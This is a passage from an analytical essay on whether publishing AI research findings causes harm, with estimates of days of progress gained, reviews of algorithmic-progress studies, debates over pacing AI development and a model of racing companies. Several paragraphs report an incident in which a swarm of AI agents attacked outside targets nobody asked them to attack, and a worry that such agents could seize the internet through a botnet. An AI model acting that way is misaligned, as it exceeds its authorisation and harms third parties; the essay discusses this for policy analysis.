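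The list of molecules was probably not what most would-be attackers lacked. Brackmann and colleagues point out that ways of making traditional chemical weapons are already known, partly published, and easier to use than anything new. *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* quotes an expert, Kosal, who says an attacker would still need sophisticated chemistry and engineering to make the substance and handle it safely, which is harder for a new chemical whose properties nobody has studied. Kosal thinks such tools may lower the barrier for an extremely motivated actor, such as a sophisticated state programme. Such an actor is also the most able to manage without the published details.

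Leaving out the details made the work harder to copy, but the review argues that the hazard was how easily the team could redirect the software, and the warning itself made that public. In Bostrom's terms, the team withheld a data hazard but released an idea hazard. There was still a reason to publish. Brackmann and colleagues found that scientists' failure to consider how their work might cause harm was often a bigger problem than bad intentions, and a vivid example could reach people who would ignore a general warning.

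Whether the warning did more good than harm also depends on what defenders can do with it. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* proposes selectively adding random errors to chemical datasets to reduce the risk of misuse while still letting researchers share the data and build beneficial models with it. This might work for new data, but it can't alter copies people have already downloaded.

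## How much can one published finding speed up AI progress?

The training trick's effect can be estimated in days of faster AI progress rather than in dollars, even though there are no attackers to count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that adoption can be fast because developers can use a better training method in their next round of pre-training (the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text). The method advances the frontier only if developers use the savings to build stronger models.

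Developers don't adopt everything that works on paper, though. According to *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), companies mostly made models and datasets larger from 2022 to 2024. By August 2025, the big labs had become more willing to change the design. DeepSeek had reworked the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that relates words to one another. Muon, an optimiser (a rule for adjusting a network's weights during training), was starting to replace the standard one, AdamW.

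Other findings speed up progress by letting companies use computing power they couldn't use before. Very large training runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, think new model designs have helped mainly by removing such obstacles, and less by reducing the compute needed for a given result. FlashAttention, for instance, makes training faster without changing the number of arithmetic operations, so it hardly counts as a compute multiplier.

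### From a multiplier to a number of days

For findings that do register, a little algebra converts the multiplier into time. Suppose that effective compute at the frontier stands at *E*₀ today and grows by a factor *g* each year, partly because companies buy more computing power and partly because methods improve. A level of capability that takes effective compute *E*\* arrives after *t* years, where

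$$E_0\,g^{t} = E^{*}, \quad \text{so} \quad t = \frac{\ln(E^{*}/E_0)}{\ln g}.$$

If every developer adopts a finding that multiplies effective compute by *m*, the starting point rises to *mE*₀. The same level then arrives sooner by

$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln m}{\ln g} \text{ years}.$$

*E*\* has dropped out, so the finding brings every later level forward by the same amount. After this one-time shift, progress continues at its old rate.

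If computing power grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year (*g* = 15). A finding with *m* = 1.1 then brings each level forward by 0.095/2.708 = 0.035 years, or about 13 days. A finding that doubles effective compute (*m* = 2) brings it forward by about 93 days, and the training trick (*m* = 1.11) by two weeks. These times are short because effective compute is already growing by about 0.7% a day. About ten tricks of this size would equal a year's improvement in methods.

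The rates of 5 and 3 are round numbers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses 4.1 for computing power and 2.8 for methods, which makes *g* about 11.5. With those rates, the two findings are worth 14 and 104 days.

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that every developer adopts the finding at once and that nobody else would have found it. But a company halfway through a large training run may have to wait for the next one. If another team would have published the same trick a week later, the paper brings progress forward by at most a week. And if the leading company discovered the trick and would have used it in secret anyway, publication speeds up only its rivals.

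But the formula can also give too low an estimate. It treats *m* as fixed, although some methods save more as training runs get larger. It also leaves out any further findings that build on the original one.

### Computing power, shared methods and "secret sauce"

A published method can speed up AI progress much only if methods matter a lot compared with computing power. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effects of the two, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and estimated the computing power used to train it as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. Most of the models came from a public leaderboard of open models. For some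 large proprietary models, they had to use a third party's guesses, which they admit are very uncertain.

They then fitted the equation

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C + \delta + \nu + \varepsilon,$$

where *y* is the score as a fraction and *C* is training compute. The term *δ* depends only on when a model came out, so it captures improvements that developers share. The term *ν* depends only on who made the model, and Mertens and colleagues call it the company's "secret sauce". It could include private methods, but also better data or better engineers. Whatever is left over, *ε*, belongs to the individual model.

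This set-up lets them express better methods as a compute multiplier. Tenfold more computing power raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. After adjusting for computing power and developer, models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) scored 0.69 higher on the same scale than models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). Without the shared improvements, the same gain would have taken 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much computing power. Measured between the midpoints of the two periods, that is a factor of roughly 3.5 a year, close to the 3 in the example.

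Mertens and colleagues used the fitted equation to break down both the improvement in the best model and the decrease in the size of the smallest major-developer model that reaches a modest score of 15%.

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
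| Firm-specific methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded separately) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, and computing power alone accounts for more than the whole rise. Its share of the best model's performance went from 77% to 88%. Below the frontier, the gains came from better methods. Minitron 4B scored slightly higher than Flan-UL2 with about a fiftieth of the computing power, and shared and firm-specific methods contributed about equally to that reduction. With small developers included, the reduction in computing power was nearly 8,000-fold. So the training trick may do more to reduce the computing power needed for existing capabilities than to create new ones. Mertens and colleagues note that this also lowers the cost for malicious users, though not necessarily for the most advanced systems.

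DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its computing power as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Across all 809 models, computing power explained 32% of the differences in scores and the developer explained about 14%, while nearly half remained unexplained. Shared methods explained only 3% to 10%, depending on which models the analysis included.

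The frontier result probably overstates the contribution of computing power. The best model in the study's first period is Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released the much larger GPT-4 in March 2023. Starting from the smaller model makes computing power rise nearly 5,000-fold, whereas 4.1-fold annual growth would give less than a twentyfold rise in two years. When Mertens and colleagues left out the proprietary models with guessed figures, the comparison ended with DeepSeek V3. Computing power then contributed 1.5 and shared methods still contributed 0.7. At the growth rates in the example, methods make up about 40% of progress (ln 3/ln 15). The study also excludes reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, so it misses one of the largest recent improvements in method.

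### How fast methods improve

The example's threefold yearly growth in methods is a common but uncertain estimate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that better pre-training methods doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is growth of 2.7 times a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3 times.

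Earlier work on image recognition found similar or slower rates. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computing power needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated a doubling time of about nine months, with an uncertainty range from under four months to more than two years.

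Newer estimates differ even more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for newer models that match older ones with less computing power, and finds that the computing power needed falls by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. It calls this method quite unreliable. Patel and Han trained small models on every combination of seven model designs and seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found a gain of only 1.57-fold a year. Over the whole period, better data contributed 12-fold and better designs 3.7-fold. They think their models were too small to show many of the gains.

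Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This includes post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoner. Its author, Anson Ho, acknowledges that the guess is rough. He also reports an objection to his 2024 study, which assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time. Correcting this could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower.

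Fortunately, the conversion into days depends only on the logarithm of *g*. With computing power still growing fivefold a year, the estimates give:

| Estimate of improvement in methods per year | Time from *m* = 1.1 | Time from *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 (Patel and Han) | 17 days | 123 days |
| 2 (Epoch AI, low end) | 15 days | 110 days |
| 2.7 (Ho and colleagues) | 13 days | 97 days |
| 10 (Epoch AI, best guess) | 9 days | 65 days |
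| 50 (Epoch AI, high end) | 6 days | 46 days |

The estimates of growth differ by a factor of more than 30, but the estimates of days saved differ by a factor of less than 3. A given finding saves less time when the field moves faster, because others would soon have reached the same point without it. If computing power stopped growing and methods still improved threefold a year, a finding that doubled efficiency would save about 230 days.

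Uncertainty about *m* is more serious, even for well-known methods. Rotary position encodings, for example, give a transformer the position of each word in a text. Published estimates of how much they improve training efficiency include 10–30%, 44% and 70%. With *g* = 15, this finding could be worth between 13 and 72 days of progress.

### The transformer and everything else

The 44% estimate comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to know which innovations produced the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing power the model needed to reach the same performance.

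Most of the components improved efficiency only slightly. A newer activation function gave a factor of 1.17, and different schedules for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) changed efficiency by less than 5%. The gains also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components separately, the results implied a combined factor of 3.55. Reverting all four at once gave a factor of only 1.33, or 2.7 by another measure. So ten training tricks may together give well under the factor of 2.9 they would give if they worked independently.

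The transformer itself, published in 2017, brought a much larger gain. It replaced an older design called the LSTM, which reads a text in sequence and carries a memory along. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. They extrapolated the advantage to about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017 and put it at 352-fold for the much larger runs of 2023.

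Gundlach and colleagues found one innovation besides the transformer whose value grows with scale. It is Chinchilla scaling, a corrected rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it gave a 3.7-fold gain by 2023. All the innovations together come to 3,360-fold. The formula counts these gains in logarithms, and on that scale the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and the transformer and Chinchilla scaling together account for 88%.

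With *g* = 15, a multiplier of 77 is worth 1.6 years and a multiplier of 352 is worth about 2.2 years, or 40 to 55 times as much as the training trick. Both figures are upper limits, because someone else might have come up with a similar design. For comparison, Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though with much higher running costs. Under the formula, that increase is worth about ten months.

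The exact numbers are uncertain. The models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI criticized an earlier version of the paper for extrapolating over five orders of magnitude of computing power. Changing the gap between the two designs' scaling rates by a quarter can move the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and the difference might come from better data, smaller innovations that the experiments didn't cover, or error. In all of these checks, the two innovations still accounted for most of the gain.

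If this is right, publication has also benefited some developers more than others. At the smallest scales that Gundlach and colleagues consider, a decade or so of better methods may have raised efficiency only about 20-fold, while companies with the largest computing budgets gained far more from the same public papers. It would also mean that the measured improvement in methods would slow if computing power stopped growing, so we can't assume it would continue at threefold a year.

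### Can an author tell in advance?

Researchers usually test new methods on small models because large ones are expensive, but small tests can mislead. Chinchilla scaling, for example, is about as efficient as the older scaling rule within the range of sizes used to derive the older rule, and is more efficient only in larger runs. Someone who had tried it on small models might have concluded that it made no difference. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some methods do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale.

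Experts can still disagree about how much a method helps years after it is published. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some parts of the network work on any given piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from this as constant, at about 2-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² arithmetic operations and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, and in both studies the gain rose with scale. Estimates can also be too high. Forethought also cites evidence that filtering out poor training data, which helps small models, can hurt when there is enough computing power.

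An author can check whether a finding's gain grows with scale by training models at several sizes and plotting the results. If the new method's curve runs parallel to the old one over a wide range, the gain is probably a fixed percentage, and the formula gives a ceiling of days or weeks. If the gap widens as the models grow, the finding could be worth much more than its present multiplier. This test is far easier for a company with a large computing budget than for a university group. It also can't show what other people will build on the finding, and a useful idea may come from a paper with a different aim. Research on models' inner workings, for example, has fed into new architectures.

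Growth in computing power makes methods like the transformer easier to recognise. Forethought argues that even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale, so somebody would almost certainly have noticed by now. The period in which one paper can speed up progress by years may therefore be short.

A small chance of a very large effect could outweigh the effect an author can measure, but for an ordinary paper the chance is too small. Suppose a paper reports a 2% saving, which is worth under three days of progress. A one-in-a-hundred chance that the method will matter as much as the transformer did in 2017 would add almost six days to the expected effect. That probability is far too high for an ordinary paper, because Gundlach and colleagues found only two innovations of this kind in 11 years, during which the field published many thousands of papers. At one in ten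 thousand, the chance adds less than an hour and a half. The possibility of another transformer is therefore a reason to look hard at a new architecture whose advantage widens with scale, but hardly a reason to withhold a training trick that saves 2%.

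## Is faster AI progress a harm?

The training trick might bring advanced AI about two weeks closer. People who accept that estimate can still disagree about whether the change is harmful, since a patient waiting for a new treatment might welcome it. The fraud method doesn't cause this disagreement, because almost nobody thinks robbing the elderly is good. Acceleration is a hazard only if AI can arrive too soon, and even the people who build AI disagree about whether it can.

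### Time to prepare

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because companies now use it to build the next generation of AI. The Hugging Face incident also alarmed him because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

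His case depends on what researchers would do with the extra time. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the day couldn't act coherently in the world, deceive people to any great extent or carry out cyberattacks. Studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of stronger systems. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. If he is right, a paper that brought AI forward by a month in 2018 did much less harm to safety research than the same paper would do now.

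In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies made a narrower request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might push capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means to slow down later and didn't call for a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

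Not all the signatories think slowing down would help. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments that some of them attached to the letter. Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. So the letter is good evidence that many insiders take the danger of speed seriously, but weak evidence that they consider the present speed harmful.

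Others think Amodei asks for too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) says he believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international agreement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI (AI that far exceeds human abilities). For people who want a treaty or a ban, faster progress also leaves less time to agree on one.

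In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he expects great benefits from it.

### The cost of waiting

Bostrom (2026) discusses those benefits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence with the right aims could cure disease and reverse ageing. If he is right, each day of delay has victims too, although nobody can name them in advance.

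He considers only people who are alive today. In his simplest comparison, they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they would have about 1,400. Let *x* be the probability that building it kills everyone. Building it immediately then raises life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \quad \text{so} \quad x < 0.97.$$

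This compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Bostrom's later models add the option of waiting while safety work reduces the risk. Suppose the risk today is 20%, and each year of safety work removes a tenth of whatever risk remains. Waiting a year raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a relative improvement of 2.5%. But if people have 40 years left on average, about one in 40 (2.5%) dies during that year, which cancels out the gain. Waiting the year is clearly worthwhile if the starting risk is 50%, because the chance of success rises from 50% to 55%, but clearly not if the starting risk is 5%.

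When waiting is best in Bostrom's models, the best delay is typically less than ten years. It is longest when safety work makes fairly slow but real progress. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is hardly any, waiting achieves little. The old, the ill and the poor should prefer an earlier date than other people, since they have less to lose and many of them would not survive a long wait.

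Bostrom's conclusion depends on leaving out future generations. He notes that from a perspective that counts everyone who might ever live, even very long delays can be right if they reduce the risk of extinction. In an opening note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that he has left out other important factors. Replying to critics in the comments, he added that he wouldn't endorse the perspective that excludes future generations, all things considered, and saw it as one component of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

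A broader moral view doesn't necessarily rule out haste, though. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Damon Binder weighs the danger of deploying a superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. He was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. If other technologies threaten extinction every year, delay also puts future generations at risk.

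Politicians have a different reason to want speed. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". According to Alberto, Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Trump's argument supports fast progress at home but not publication, because a government that wants to beat a rival has good reason to keep a good training trick from that rival.

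Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that faster research would change the world quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between methods, applications and adoption, which advance on different timescales, and they expect transformative effects to take decades. If they are right, a paper that brings a method forward by two weeks may not bring its effects forward at all, because slow adoption would still delay them. They also warn that drastic measures to prevent a loss of control would make things much worse if AI proves to be an ordinary technology. The argument about slow adoption is a good reply to worries about jobs or institutions. It works less well for a case like Hugging Face, where agents attacked outside systems during a company's own tests, before any customer had adopted anything.

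In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan take a middle position. They think slowing AI could mean losing cures and cheap robotic labour, so governments shouldn't do it lightly, but that the United States should prepare to do it in case the dangers prove real. They look for preparations that would do little harm if the risks turn out to be exaggerated.

### What one more month buys

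Amodei expects that extra time will make AI safer, and Bostrom's timing models assume that it does. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works out when this is true. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The modeled catastrophe is a disastrous failure or a loss of control over AI, and Gan assumes that this danger ends with the takeoff period.

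Danger comes from two sources. Companies face state hazard while they have a model of a given capability in use, and it adds up month by month. They face step hazard when they train a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it adds up with each gain in capability, whether the gain takes a week or a year. Safety knowledge reduces both. The hazard at any moment, meaning the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet, is

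$$\lambda = \left[\,h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\,\right] e^{-S}.$$

Here *F* is capability, which rises from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end, and $\dot{F}$ is the speed at which it rises. *h*(*F*) is the state hazard at capability *F*, *k*(*F*) is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. The total danger is the danger from systems already in use plus the danger from the current rate of change, and safety knowledge reduces their sum.

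Adding up λ over the takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). A cumulative hazard of 1.39, for instance, means a 75% probability.

Slower progress lets companies reach each new level with more safety knowledge, so the dangers still ahead shrink. It also keeps them at each level for longer, which adds state hazard. Gan combines the two effects in the value of a month,

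$$V(x) = \frac{H'(x)}{\tau(x)},$$

where *x* is the share of computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. *H*′(*x*) is the hazard that a little more research adds, and *τ*(*x*) is the number of months it saves. Read in the other direction, *V* is the fall in cumulative hazard for each month of delay. In the baseline case at full speed, an extra month removes 10.8% through learning and adds 2.6% through exposure, which leaves about 8.3%. These percentages are amounts of cumulative hazard (8.3% means 0.083). When the probability of catastrophe is 75%, an extra month lowers it by about two percentage points.

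The case for delay needs both useful safety work and dangers that grow with capability. If safety research taught nobody anything, *V* would be negative at every speed, because slowing down would only lengthen the exposure, and a cautious company ought to hurry. Even steady learning isn't always enough to make *V* positive. If every level of capability is equally dangerous and there is no step hazard, the new knowledge has no greater danger ahead to reduce, so another month only adds another month of risk.

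The result therefore depends heavily on how much a month of safety work achieves, and Gan bases that figure on another group's judgement. The AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, had described a scenario in which full-speed development carries a 75% risk and a system of outside safety assessments cuts it to about 40%. Gan treats the assessments as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, then chooses the rate of learning that produces the 40%. At that rate, a year of safety work multiplies all later hazard by 0.36. This reduces the later hazard from 1.39 to 0.49, the pause itself adds about 0.02, and the total of 0.51 corresponds to a 40% risk. The calculation is consistent, but it isn't evidence that a year of safety work would be this productive.

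A month is less valuable if the rate of learning is much lower, because researchers achieve less in it, and also if the rate is much higher, because little hazard remains to remove. Bostrom found the same pattern with a quite different model, so the pattern probably doesn't depend on the details of either model.

### Racing companies and a common rule

Gan next asks how fast three competing companies would develop AI. Each keeps 5% of its computing power for safety research and divides the rest between capability research and customers. A catastrophe at any company destroys the business of all three, but each company worries only about losing its own. Each could also win a large commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds of beating a given rival by 2.5.

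Under a rule that bound all three companies, another month of delay would be justified whenever it lowered cumulative hazard by more than 0.25%, the monthly cost of waiting for profits. A company deciding alone would wait only if the month lowered hazard by more than about 8.3%. Ignoring its rivals' losses triples the threshold to 0.75%, and the chance of taking the prize from them adds another 7.5%.

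| Arrangement | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate companies, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that allows at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan assumes the whole first row, taking the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project's scenario and setting the prize's sensitivity to speed so that racing companies choose to spend 50%. The model contributes the comparison with the other rows. With a full-speed risk of 25%, the value of a month at racing speed falls from 8.3% to 1.7%, and a common rule reduces the risk to 3.8%, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Even the benefit of coordination therefore depends heavily on how dangerous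 one thinks AI is.

The 69-month figure is somewhat doubtful. A research share of 0.06% is close to a halt, and takeoff ends only because Gan assumes that computing power still doubles every six months, which would multiply it about 2,900-fold over 69 months. Companies might not buy that many chips if they were hardly improving their models.

One company acting alone achieves much less than the common rule. If it cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop is 27% of the one under the common rule. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem without a model: each company can slow itself but not the others, so all of them move faster than any of them thinks wise.

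Better safety methods can also make the companies go faster. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and the companies keep their old speed, the risk falls from 75% to 63%. But the companies respond by increasing capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. In this model, publishing a safety finding still helps, but the companies' faster pace cancels part of the benefit.

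Gan calls the numbers an illustrative scenario and lists several limits. Companies choose one research share and keep to it, so they can't react to a rival who pulls ahead. Their income from customers during takeoff doesn't count, and their safety effort is fixed in the main results. Computing power grows at the same rate whatever happens, and safety learning doesn't speed up as the total grows. The common rule also serves the companies' joint interests. It leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which would favour more delay, and the benefit of earlier cures to patients, which would favour less.

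The model also fails under some assumptions. If takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months, or carries a risk below about 11.8%, no value for the prize's sensitivity makes companies choose the 50% that Gan started from. In a short takeoff, each month at a given level is so dangerous that slowing down adds a lot of exposure. A month is then worth less, when people would have the least time to react.

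### Would publishing everything slow the race?

In the race, each company keeps its findings to itself. Gan concludes that if every company instead published every capability finding at once, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. They would work from the same knowledge, so research by one would move all of them forward together, and none could win the prize by hurrying. A company that did more research would also raise the hazard for everyone by as much as it sped everyone up, so it would weigh the whole danger against the gain in time.

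This argument reverses the usual worry about acceleration, but it assumes complete and immediate publication. Gan points out that real releases come after a delay that gives the publisher a head start, that companies keep some research private, and that foreign rivals also read what they publish. A single paper on a training trick is far from complete publication, so it gives readers a more efficient method without removing their reasons to race.

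The model also leaves out the most obvious way publication speeds up progress, which is that companies learn things from each other that they had missed. Gan treats the shared research effort as the average of the companies' contributions, so three companies that each spend 50% and share everything progress exactly as fast as one company spending 50% alone. With complete openness, this omission might not matter, since the companies could cut their research further to compensate. But if they publish only occasional papers, they still have an incentive to race, and the papers speed them up further.

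Bostrom was more worried about openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought that openness about safety measures and developers' goals was plausibly good for both people alive now and future generations, but that openness about source code and science could tighten competition around the time advanced AI arrives. A developer with rivals close behind can't easily adopt a safety measure that delays it by a few months.

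Bostrom and Gan reach different conclusions partly because they assume different amounts of openness. If nobody can ever gain a lead, nobody has a reason to race. But if publication keeps rivals close together and a lead of a few weeks can still decide who wins, the race may be more intense than it would be under secrecy. AI companies that publish some findings and withhold others are much closer to the second situation.

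### Chips that wait for a method

Delaying a method doesn't stop companies from buying chips. Bostrom's 2026 paper lists this as one of the ways a pause could backfire. If hardware keeps improving while AI development stands still, developers will have a lot of unused computing power when the pause ends, and AI may then advance explosively. People will also have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems. In an extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, where nobody can control them.

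A withheld finding could have the same effect on a smaller scale. For example, the transformer's estimated advantage over the older design grew more than fourfold between 2017 and 2023 as training runs got larger. If Google's researchers had kept it secret for six years and nobody else had found anything similar, the field might have made the larger jump all at once. This hardly matters for an ordinary training trick, because a saving of a tenth stays the same proportion when companies apply it to more chips.

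Gan's model contains the same mechanism. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens takeoff only from 18 to 22.1 months, because a slower company has more computing power by the time it reaches each level of capability. Gan doesn't examine a delay before takeoff, but the same equations can be used to estimate its effect. Suppose takeoff starts a year later and computing power quadruples in the meantime. Gan assumes that the pace of progress rises with the square root of computing power, so takeoff would start at twice the pace and last about 11 months instead of 18. The year's delay would therefore postpone the end of takeoff by only about five months, and it would make the most dangerous period shorter and progress during it faster.

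The strength of this argument depends on why companies buy chips. Gan and Bostrom both describe hardware that keeps advancing regardless of AI progress, but companies invest in computing power largely because AI is improving and customers pay for it. A slower field would attract less money. Without the transformer, the training runs of 2023 would probably have been much smaller, and so would the jump. The stockpile is most likely to build up during a short delay, when companies have already ordered the chips and expect to use them soon.

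### An earlier start or a faster final stretch

The training trick brings every later level of capability forward by the same two weeks, so takeoff, the stretch from AI that automates engineering to AI that surpasses all experts, begins earlier but lasts as long as before. Another finding might leave the start date unchanged but shorten takeoff from 18 months to 17. Both would be acceleration hazards, but the time lost comes before takeoff in the first case and during it in the second.

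Gan's value of a month applies to the length of takeoff, so multiplying it by half a month would give the harm of the training trick only if the trick shortened takeoff. If the trick instead makes takeoff begin sooner, the loss is two weeks of preparation beforehand. That time is worth less if safety researchers can learn little until they can study the dangerous systems, as Amodei thought in 2023. Regulators and banks' security staff may value it more, because they can pass laws and strengthen their systems without studying the most advanced models.

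Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the first system with general human-level abilities is built, when researchers can test the system itself and use it to help them. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his models, building the system sooner is better in many scenarios, and it is often best to pause briefly, for months to a few years, before deploying it fully.

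On that view, publishing the training trick now could even do good. But the advice works only if someone can enforce the pause, and in Gan's race each company would go ahead rather than lose the prize. Someone who doubts that companies will pause therefore has no reason to help them reach that point sooner.

Lifland's forecasts show how a measure can affect the two periods differently. Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve their next ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The time between those milestones would therefore increase by very roughly 1.5 to 3 months. He estimates that postponing a single pre-training run by six weeks, as Anthropic did, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or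 three days if other research continues. These estimates are medians from wide distributions, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low.

An earlier start could still matter to someone who takes a very long view. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord asks what humanity gains if all progress happens a year sooner. If something unrelated to progress, such as an asteroid, will end humanity on a fixed date, people gain an extra year at the most advanced stage. But if progress itself causes the end, the end may also come a year sooner, and then the gain disappears. Ord concludes that the case for advancing progress in general is weak until we know more about the connection between progress and humanity's end. He suggests trying to advance some kinds of progress relative to others.

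The harm from an AI finding therefore depends on what the method speeds up as well as on how many days it saves. A cheaper way to train models helps nearly every kind of AI work, and mostly makes the final stretch of AI development start sooner. A method that lets AI systems design and run their own experiments could also make that stretch shorter. Evaluators and safety researchers would then have less time just when they had the most to learn from the systems they were studying.

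## What does withholding change, and for how long?

If a team works out how to let AI systems run their own experiments and withholds the method, safety researchers gain only the time until somebody else works it out. The team has to ask when another developer would have found the method, whereas for a misuse hazard it has to ask whether the would-be attacker would have got the knowledge some other way. Even if withholding would delay both by about four years, publishing the acceleration finding might change almost nothing, while publishing the misuse finding might lead to deaths.

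### The harm done before rediscovery

Suppose that publishing a finding would raise the chance of a mass-casualty attack by 1 in 10,000 a year, and that such an attack would kill 100,000 people. Each year in which attackers have the finding then costs ten expected deaths. If someone else would publish it in four years anyway, a team that publishes today adds four years of danger, or 40 expected deaths. A defence could end the danger sooner, so in general the added harm is

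$$\Delta H = \Delta p \times D \times \min(T_r, T_d),$$

where Δ*p* is the yearly rise in the probability of an attack, *D* is the number of deaths, *T*ᵣ is the number of years until rediscovery and *T*_d is the number of years until an adequate defence.

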